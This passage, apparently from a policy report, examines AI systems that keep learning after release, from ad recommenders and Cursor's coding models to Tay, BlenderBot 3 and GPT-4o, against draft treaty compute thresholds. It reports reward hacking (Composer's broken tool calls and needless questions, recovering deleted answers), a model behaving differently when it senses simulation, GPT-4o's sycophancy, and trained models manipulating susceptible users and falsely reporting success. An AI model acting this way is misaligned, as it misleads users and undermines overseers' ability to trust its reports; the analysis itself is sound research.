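Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, uses several such models. *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes a generative recommender, trained partly with reinforcement learning, that handled a quarter of requests in two of the company's apps. Time spent in the apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24%. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that now serves more than ten families of these models to an average of 400 million daily users. Kuaishou's cluster replaced weights on running servers up to 107 times a minute, whereas language-model software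 commonly assumes that weights stay fixed while a server runs.

Before a new version of a recommendation model goes live, Kuaishou's software automatically checks that the model's weights, inputs and outputs fit the serving system. This confirms that the model will run, but it doesn't test whether the recommendations are good.

YouTube went further and started from a general language model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 on viewing histories and video descriptions so they could handle video identifiers as well as words. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to predict which video a person would click. The version they tested against YouTube's existing recommender uses about 0.9 billion parameters for each token and trains continuously on roughly 250 million examples a day. Adding its suggestions raised the click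 rate on recommendation panels by 0.76% for long videos and 4.96% for short ones.

Whether a treaty restricts training like PLUM's can depend on how the treaty counts repeated updates. If each example is 1,536 tokens long, as in PLUM's scaling experiments, and training takes the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, a day of updates uses about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is below the 10²² FLOP at which the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would require a report. If the updates count as one continuous run, the total would pass that threshold on the fifth day. In the seventh week it would pass 10²³ FLOP, above which the draft bans post-training.

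Other companies' descriptions suggest that frequent updates to language-model recommenders are becoming routine. *RankGR* (2026) describes a large-language-model recommender that trains on a stream of new data and sends updated weights to its servers every hour.

Kuaishou also uses models to produce training signals for other models. *From Understanding to Action* (2026) describes the company's advertising system for local services. Once a day, a large language model analyses past interactions and produces guidance on what users want and how to recommend it. A smaller model learns from this guidance and from new user behaviour, and it alone answers live requests. Revenue was 4.5% higher than with the previous system. Read literally, ControlAI's condition that AIs must not improve other AIs would forbid this arrangement, even though the improved model only recommends ads.

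The company's live-stream advertising system, described in *TAGR* (2026), goes further towards producing its own training signal. The current model generates candidate recommendations, and a second network, the reward model, estimates how much engagement and commercial value each would bring. These estimates then train the first model. Both networks keep learning from the same stream of user activity, so people's behaviour still influences the scores, but the first model can learn from a candidate before anyone has reacted to it.

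### Which clicks a ranker gets to see

Even a ranker that learns only from real clicks affects its own training data, because people can click only on what it shows them. Suppose two ads with equal bids compete for one place. People would click the first 5% of the time and the second 6%, but the model estimates 5% and 3%. The first ad keeps winning the auction, and its clicks confirm the model's estimate. The second never appears, so no direct evidence corrects the error. The model may still learn something from similar ads that do appear. Engineers can also collect better evidence by occasionally showing ads that the model rates poorly, although this costs money whenever the model was right.

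A new recommender can widen or narrow the range of this evidence. He et al. counted how many different videos made up 95% of each model's recommendations. PLUM's count was 2.6 times the older model's for long videos and 13 times for short ones. Users could therefore react to many videos that the older model would rarely have shown, and future versions could train on those reactions.

Engineers influence the training signal too. ByteDance's users may take days to buy something they have seen, so Monolith stores the details of what it showed them until a purchase arrives. Because non-clicks vastly outnumber clicks, it trains on only a sample of the non-clicks and corrects its predictions afterwards. YouTube's engineers wrote a formula that scores each click, and PLUM trains more often on clicks with high scores. In both systems, people chose what counts as success, but the ranker's selections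 helped determine which items users could click or buy.

A ranker might also change the people it learns from. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) consider a recommender whose developers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It could score better by learning more about its users, as intended, or by changing who uses the service or what they like, so that their clicks become easier to predict. The researchers call such a change "auto-induced distributional shift". An incentive to cause it is "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive were not there.

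Google's click rule shows how an incentive to influence users can stay hidden. Each update compares one prediction with one outcome, and the formula doesn't reward the model for how today's ad affects tomorrow's users. If training instead rewarded a recommender for what people did over the following month, influencing them could raise the reward. Krueger and colleagues warn that changing the learning algorithm or the training set-up can expose a previously hidden incentive. A company could create this problem without updating the model's weights more often.

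### The five facts for three systems

| | Thunderbird's filter | Monolith | PLUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One user's spam filter, lastingly | Embeddings every minute or so and other weights daily, lastingly | Weights of a model that started as Gemini, lastingly |
| Who starts the update | The user, by marking messages | An automatic process that engineers set up | An automatic process that engineers set up |
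| Training signal | The user's junk and not-junk marks | Clicks, likes and purchases among items the system showed | Clicks on recommended videos, scored by an engineer's formula |
| Measured gain | No figure for a single update | 0.2 to 0.4 AUC points in simulation, 14% to 18% in a live test | Up to 5% more clicks from adding the model, with no figure for daily updates |
| Testing before use | None, but users can check the junk folder and correct mistakes | Experiments on the method, but no human review of each update | Live experiments on the system as a whole |

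All three systems meet the weight-change test if the spam filter's word probabilities count as weights. Whether they meet the own-output test is less clear, because people supply the judgements but the systems influence what people see and judge.

### The argument from precedent

These systems support the view that changing weights after release is not dangerous in itself. They have made enormous numbers of updates, often without individual checks, and their function has remained filtering spam or ranking ads. The updates often served to keep up with a changing world. Graham hoped that filters that adapted to new spam would make spamming unprofitable. Six years later, Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that machine learning had turned into "a cat and mouse game between spammers and filter authors".

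This learning did not lead to runaway self-improvement because a better estimate of whether someone will click an ad does not help a model write a better learning algorithm. Engineers at Google and Facebook made those improvements, and people also made the move from a single-layer click model to recommenders based on Gemini. The updates changed a model's weights but could not alter its design.

A spam filter chooses a folder, and a click model produces a probability. Neither could have written software or planned a cyberattack however long it trained, so their safe record is weak evidence that systems with those abilities, such as coding models, can safely learn from their users without supervision.

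Continuous learning can do harm even without runaway improvement. Nelson and colleagues showed that outsiders could exploit a spam filter's learning to block a victim's legitimate mail. A recommender trained to increase the time people spend in an app may succeed in ways that harm them, without improving at anything else. A test for capability gains that measured only general skills would miss both problems.

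The precedent still applies fairly well to today's generative recommenders, because most of them produce only item identifiers. Starting from a language model also helped YouTube only slightly. A study by He and colleagues measured how often the video a person went on to watch was among a model's top ten suggestions. The rate was 27% for a model that started from random weights and trained on YouTube's data before fine-tuning, and 28% for one that started from Gemini's weights.

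The comparison with spam filters is weaker for a recommender that keeps a language model's other abilities. After training on YouTube's data, and before the final fine-tuning for recommendation, PLUM's models could still write ordinary text. He et al. suggest that future versions might produce text and video identifiers together. Such a recommender could learn every day from how people reacted to what it wrote, which would make it more like a chatbot or a coding assistant.

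## Cursor's coding models, retrained on live users every few hours

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its maker, also called Cursor, has retrained two of its models, Tab and Composer, on what programmers do with the models' output. Unlike spam filters and ad rankers, both models write software. Tab suggests small edits while someone types. Composer is an agent that takes a request in plain language, then reads files, edits them and runs commands.

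### When Tab should show nothing

Tab runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, which comes to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough about the next edit, Tab shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so it is better to show nothing when the user's next edit is impossible to guess.

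One way to show users fewer bad suggestions is to filter them with a separate model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, did this in 2022. A small model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked any that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers instead changed Tab's own weights so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

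They used a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. The policy is the model that chooses actions, here Tab, and its actions are the possible suggestions plus showing nothing. The model chooses with some randomness, and users' reactions determine the reward. The gradient of the average reward J is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

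where s is the state of the user's code, a is the action, R is the reward and E stands for an average over actions that the current model chooses. Following this gradient amounts to taking the average of many REINFORCE steps, and each logged suggestion supplies one sample.

In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

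$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes no suggestion below that threshold. Rewards of 0.85 and −0.15 would lower the threshold to 15%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Suppose a single weight controls how often Tab shows a certain kind of suggestion, and Tab currently shows it with probability q = 0.5. If the weight acts through the same S-shaped function as in Google's click model, the slope of the average reward is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25), where p is the fraction of these suggestions that users accept. Training adjusts the weight according to this slope, and the model doesn't have to output an estimate of p. If users accept 40% of these suggestions, the slope is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, and training makes them more frequent. If users accept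 20%, the slope is −0.0125, and training makes them less frequent.

The formula requires on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and see how people react. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 steps a day. Because release is part of training, a rule about weights that change "after release" is harder to apply.

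The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. Programmers are interrupted much less often, but these figures don't show that Tab writes better code.

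Tab also gets no direct feedback on suggestions it withholds, just as an ad ranker gets no clicks on ads it doesn't show. If the model almost never makes a certain kind of suggestion, retraining will be slow to adjust when users start to want it.

RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Tab's training with open software. The team modified an editor plugin to report a suggestion as accepted if the user pressed Tab within ten seconds. It had too few users, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the completions from 0 to 10 instead. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on a test set of about 1,000 samples, scoring higher than a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series. Because DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied both the rewards and the test scores, some of the gain may reflect what that model tends to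 score highly. The substitution matters for anyone drafting an own-output test because it shows that the training method can stay the same while the judgement moves from people to another AI system.

### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite closely, but it is much harder to simulate how the programmer behaves. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano says the model can also sometimes tell when an environment is simulated, and then behaves differently. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

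*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor first collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how people respond, and Cursor's data systems turn those responses into rewards. The training procedure then updates all the model's weights. Engineers run the new checkpoint through a set of tests that includes CursorBench, a benchmark made from Cursor staff's own coding sessions. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint.

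The tests check whether the model has become worse, so they might not stop an update that made it much better at something dangerous, such as breaking into other computers.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the retrained model and others the original. The retrained model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles produced these gains, so it's unclear from these figures whether later updates helped more or less than earlier ones.

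Other training brought much larger improvements. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives CursorBench scores of 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2, and attributes Composer 2's performance to continued pretraining on code and a large reinforcement learning run in simulated sessions. A benchmark score and a rate of kept edits are not directly comparable, but the live updates seem to have refined a model that already worked well.

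Cassano says live training can improve a good model but can't create one, because people won't use a bad coding agent and so won't produce any feedback. Live training is also inefficient. In a simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. A real user's request gets one attempt, and if the user is pleased, it is unclear whether the model did well or the task was easy. Training needs large batches to average out such differences. Mistakes also do more harm in live training, because a strange answer wastes a customer's time instead of just some computing time.

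When Jackson and colleagues wrote their account, most users reacted to Composer's edits within an hour. The team expected agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would judge finished work. Cassano said the retraining cycle would probably have to get longer too.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

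Live training twice taught Composer to raise its reward, or avoid losing it, in ways Cursor did not want.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing. This could happen because a policy gradient update on a failed attempt makes attempting the task less likely, which makes other outputs, including broken calls, more likely. Broken calls received no penalty because Cursor discarded those examples. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and giving them negative rewards.

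The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward didn't penalise extra ones, and without a correction the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

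Both failures resemble Tab's intended behaviour. Cursor gave Tab a reward of zero for showing nothing because that is often the right choice. With Composer, which people use to get work done, Cursor accidentally created similar ways to avoid a penalty.

### Do real users make cheating harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any stage between the user and the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing beyond the benchmark reveals the problem. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so an attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report.

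Composer 2.5's training in simulated sessions supports part of this argument. Some tasks required the model to rebuild a feature that an agent had deleted from a codebase. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Tricks that depend on recovering a deleted answer can't succeed on a real request for a new feature, because no answer exists yet.

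The two problems in live training fit the argument less well. Users may well have disliked Composer's broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their dislike never affected the reward. Users could see that Composer was asking questions instead of editing, yet the reward continued to favour the questions until engineers intervened. The engineers noticed this by monitoring the rate of editing, and they also used monitoring tools to find the tricks in Composer 2.5's simulated training. Jackson and colleagues don't explain what exposed the broken calls.

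Their argument that raising the reward produces a better model also depends on the reward capturing what users want. Reward hacking occurs when it doesn't. Outsiders can't judge how closely Cursor's reward matches what users want, because the company hasn't published the formula and Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal for Composer 2.

Users can't object to flaws they don't notice. Code with a security hole may stay in a product for months without complaint, and it would earn a reward for kept edits just as sound code would. People may also like answers that are bad for them, as OpenAI found when training on users' ratings helped make GPT-4o flattering. Users who abandon Composer for another model may not complain either. Live users probably make crude cheating easier to detect, but only if engineers monitor more than the reward.

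### How small updates add up against a compute limit

As with YouTube's PLUM, whether the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty would allow Composer's live training depends on what counts as one run.

Cursor hasn't published how much computation each retraining cycle uses, so the following figures are only illustrative. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists Composer 2 at 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. That size comes from Kimi K2.5, the open Chinese model on which Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Composer 1.5, which Cursor used for the live test, may have been a different size. When the first Composer came out, Willison noted that a Cursor researcher avoided saying whether it was built on an existing model.

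A forward pass, in which the model processes text without learning, takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training takes about three times as much because it also has to calculate gradients. Jackson and colleagues give the amount of data only as "billions" of tokens per cycle. With 3 billion tokens, the total is

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^9) \approx 6 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

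This is about one-seventeenth of the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft. Cassano's rounder figure of 30 billion active parameters hardly changes the result. Using all 1.04 trillion parameters would be a serious error, because it would give almost 2 × 10²² FLOP and put every cycle above the threshold.

If the cycles run back to back, there are 4.8 a day, and they add up as follows.

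| What counts as one run | Total FLOP | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| One five-hour cycle | 6 × 10²⁰ | No oversight |
| One day of cycles | 3 × 10²¹ | No oversight |
| One week | 2 × 10²² | Report in advance |
| 30 days | 8 × 10²² | Report in advance |
| 90 days | 2.5 × 10²³ | Banned as post-training |
| One year | 10²⁴ | Banned as post-training |

The sum passes the reporting threshold on the fourth day and reaches the ban threshold of 10²³ FLOP after about five weeks. Reaching the ban threshold would take about 15 weeks if each cycle used 1 billion tokens, and 11 days if each used 10 billion. A single cycle would have to use about 52 billion tokens to require a report by itself.

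Cursor used less precise arithmetic for parts of Composer 2's training, but this wouldn't reduce the total. The draft counts the number of operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

The cycles could reasonably be counted as separate training runs or as one long run. Each has its own data and tests, and Cursor can stop after any cycle, which suggests that they are separate. But each cycle also starts from the weights the previous one produced, so what the model learns accumulates. If regulators always counted cycles separately, a developer could divide a forbidden training run into hundreds of permitted ones.

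A limit on computation in any 30-day period would prevent most such splitting. Under the figures above, a 30-day limit of 10²³ FLOP would let Composer's cycles continue indefinitely. The same limit on all training since the treaty took effect would stop them after five weeks, however little the model had improved. A treaty would have to specify the period and whether the count returns to zero when a company moves to a new base model.

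MIRI says its proposed agreement would ideally limit capabilities directly, but it limits computation because developers can measure capabilities only after training, when it may be too late. This is less of a concern for a five-hour update to an already tested model, since one update is unlikely to change it much. Before release, testers could compare each updated model with both the previous checkpoint and a fixed earlier one. Without the fixed checkpoint, many small gains could each pass inspection but add up to a large one.

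### Learning from corrections at Tencent

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes another coding system trained on live use, which learned code completion from developers at Tencent Cloud. Tab's simplified reward reflects whether a user wanted a suggestion, but Echo also shows the model what the user wanted instead.

When the model offers a completion, Echo records the code just before and after the cursor. It then tracks the gap between them until the user changes the surrounding code or moves to another file. The code in the gap at that point becomes the training target. If the model suggested a line that multiplies price by quantity, and the user added a discount, the model would learn to produce the line with the discount. A second language model trims the target to a length that a person can check in seconds.

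The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The trained model also worked well for users outside the company, and its performance kept improving as the researchers added data. The improvement came largely from outside the system, because users' corrections supplied knowledge the model lacked. However, when a user accepts a suggestion without editing it, the model's own text can become the training target. A strict own-output test might therefore treat two examples from the same programmer differently.

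Cursor has also used its customers' data in a conventional training run. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained the model in part on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. That is roughly a thousand times the data used in one of Composer's live cycles. The weight-change test would cover every five-hour update to Composer but not this training, because it took place before Grok 4.5 was released.

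SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Cursor's product page for Composer 2.5 describes live training that delivers an improved checkpoint "multiple times a day". When it released Grok 4.5, the company said it would keep offering Composer 2.5. It is less clear whether the live training still runs, since the model menu on Cursor's homepage, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, lists Grok but not Composer.

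### What each test would cover

| | Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights, lastingly | All the model's weights, lastingly |
| Who starts the update | Cursor, through a process its engineers built | Cursor, through a process its engineers built |
| Training signal | Users accept or reject suggestions | Users' responses to the agent's work, which Cursor converts into rewards |
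| Measured gain | 28% higher acceptance rate with 21% fewer suggestions | 2.28% more edits kept and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups |
| Testing before use | None reported for individual checkpoints | Cursor tests each checkpoint for regressions |

Both models meet the weight-change test. Whether they meet the own-output test depends on whether it covers training on outputs that the model writes but users judge. The reported gains are modest and concern how well the products suit their users, so they don't show whether either model has become better at AI research or cyberattacks.

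Cursor's training before release relies more heavily on signals from AI systems. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at a point where the model had made a mistake. It then trained the model without the hint to imitate its own response with the hint. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified problems and how to check the solutions, and large groups of agents built and refined the training environments. Cursor says that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build, and that this was one way the previous model sped up progress on the next. Ad rankers did not help their developers in this way. A ban that covered only weight changes after release would stop Composer from learning from its users' complaints, but it would still allow agents to build the training environments for a more capable successor.

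## Tay, BlenderBot 3 and GPT-4o: who modifies a chatbot that learns from its users

Programmers who use Cursor's models can usually find out whether the code works, but people who talk to a chatbot often can't check its answers. Some users also try to make the chatbot misbehave. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each released a chatbot that learned from such users, or that the company expected to learn from them. Anyone writing a ban on self-modification would have to decide who is modifying a chatbot when its users' reactions lead to an update.

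### What Microsoft published about Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a young American woman. Within a day Tay had posted tweets denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline.

The usual explanation is that users taught Tay to do this, and Microsoft encouraged people to think that it learned from conversation. In its launch text, which Ftrain reproduced, Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. After the offensive posts began, the company said in a statement quoted by Ingram (2016) that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan joined in once it was clear that people could get Tay to say almost anything.

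The company's apology, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), blames a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it doesn't identify. It also doesn't mention whether anything users wrote changed Tay's weights. Three mechanisms could have produced the offensive posts, and they differ in what they changed:

- Tay repeated phrases on request, as Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, pointed out. Getting a program to repeat a sentence doesn't modify it.
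- Tay may have added users' remarks to a store of past conversations. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, describe Tay and its Chinese predecessor XiaoIce as searching stored "conversation scenarios" and ranking the possible answers. New entries would change Tay's behaviour lastingly without changing a weight.
- Tay may have updated its weights as it went along. Smerity thought it entirely possible that it did no such online learning, because many of the most widely discussed posts were almost exact copies of older text.

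Smerity had no inside knowledge either, and a copied reply could have come from Tay's original training data or from a later addition to its stored data, so nobody outside Microsoft can say whether Tay meets the weight-change test. To show that its chatbot was not modifying itself, Microsoft would need records of what changed and when. People could hardly have reviewed every post, since Tay produced more than 93,000 tweets in its short time online.

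### How Meta filtered BlenderBot 3's users

Meta published far more about its own chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta opened to US adults in August 2022. The paper's full title says the chatbot "continually" learns, but a footnote explains that training happens in large batches and that the model does not update while people use it.

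Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, a menu let them mark the reply as off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or bad for some other reason. Anyone who didn't want to share a conversation for research could untick a box.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report what Meta did with over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from BlenderBot 3 users. About 30% of participants had sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot. A small trial before the launch and any press coverage had attracted much less hostility. The data a chatbot learns from therefore depend partly on publicity, which neither its users nor its engineers fully control.

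*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a companion study, tested ways to remove hostile feedback. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users. Half were helpers who labelled messages correctly, and half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The trolls raised the classifier's error rate from 4% to 31%.

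The best filter divided the data into parts and checked each part with a model trained on the rest. If a user's labels differed from the model's predictions too often, the filter removed everything from that user. It then removed individual suspicious labels from the remaining users. This cut the error rate to 12%, compared with 8% for a perfect filter given the list of labels that came from trolls.

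A filter that judges users by their whole record works because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. But when trolls submitted only unsafe messages and labelled them all safe, it raised the error rate from 21% to 28%, possibly because it has to learn what is normal from the contaminated data.

Even well-meant ratings were unreliable. Xu and colleagues asked paid workers to judge replies that users had marked as inappropriate, and the workers rated 46% of them good. In experiments with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not significantly improve the model.

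The researchers therefore trained a reward model on the workers' judgements, users' ratings and existing safety datasets. They used it to label BlenderBot's logged replies as good or bad, including those no user had rated. They discarded replies labelled good if they came from conversations where the user had written something unsafe. They then trained the chatbot to imitate the remaining good replies. For bad replies, the training lowered the probability of each word relative to an alternative to which the model gave a high probability.

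Three rounds of this produced BlenderBot 3x. The share of replies that paid workers rated good rose from 85.3% to 88.7%, then 90.9% and finally 94.4%. Public users also gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the final version's replies, up from 2.12%.

The training alone did not make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the retrained smaller version gave safe replies 60% of the time, down from 64%. Xu and colleagues fixed this by adding examples in which the chatbot changed the subject when a conversation became unsafe, and others that discouraged it from doing so in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies then rose above 99%. The researchers chose this behavior after users had shown where the chatbot failed.

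### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year without changing its name. By April 2025, about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. The update OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

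OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. For each update, OpenAI trains a pretrained model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also used more recent training data and changed how the model handled memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

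OpenAI hasn't published its reward formula, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w in the total, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w$$

At w = 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer 0.66. At w = 0.4, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering answer 0.72. The two scores are equal at w = 1/3, so a modest change in w can reverse which answer training favours, even though each signal still scores both answers the same as before.

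Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company decided that the users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

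The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the model had just been trained to improve. If flattery raises the ratings, a test based on them will show an improvement.

OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

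OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to measure sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the statistics look good. The update would probably have passed a capability-gain test, because the damage was a change in how the model treated people.

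### Training that singled out susceptible users

GPT-4o flattered users in general, but training on feedback can also produce a model that behaves badly with only a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to simulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the simulated users talked to the latest version and rated it, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

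The conversations covered four situations, and the training had a different effect in each:

| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, asks for support | To encourage the user |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | To report success, or to discourage the user from booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
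| A user asks about politics | To agree with the user, however extreme the view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In most of this work every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first situation with mostly sensible users, who rated good advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions. It encouraged only them and gave the others appropriate advice.

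Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and score harmful encouragement +1 and good advice −1, while the other 98% do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice produces an average reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement produces −0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest good advice produces the highest average, 1. Because that is only 0.04 more than good advice for everyone, a developer who monitors average satisfaction would see a small improvement and no sign of harm.

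The models trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests were little help either. Mixing in safety training improved some benchmark scores but did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking situation, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

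The study used simulated users, who may have been easier to exploit than real ones. Williams and colleagues cite concurrent research by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. They expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the person rating it. A chatbot with a record of a user's earlier conversations has much more information about that person.

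### Polite thanks for failed work

Feedback can also mislead a model without any manipulation. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that worked during the day and trained overnight on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the main model. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations of up to a year and varied who judged the attempts.

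In most of the experiments, the model shopped in a simulated online store and received a score out of 100. When training used the true outcomes, the average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When training used the model's own judgments of its work, the score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 by the end of the second. In year-long runs where the model also saw the user's comments before judging its work, the average score ended at 5.

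Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate judge model, which read users' reactions and did not change during a run. The judge sometimes mistook politeness for approval. In one case, the model being trained had bought nothing for a simulated shopper, who thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave this the top score. Three of five runs collapsed after training on one to three such mistakes on the first night, and the models in those runs almost stopped buying anything.

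An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the result with true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of the attempts they had learned from were failures. The judge accepted only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

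A better judge can't help when the user doesn't know what happened. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking correctly, and many thanked it for work it had got wrong. As a result, 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. The larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered its success rate, to 13%, so the misleading thanks can't explain the whole decline.

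The models were small, the users were simulated, and the models mostly learned to complete a purchase in the shop. Larger models may judge themselves better. Still, the results suggest that an update can be harmful even when everyone involved is honest.

### Sorting feedback before learning from it

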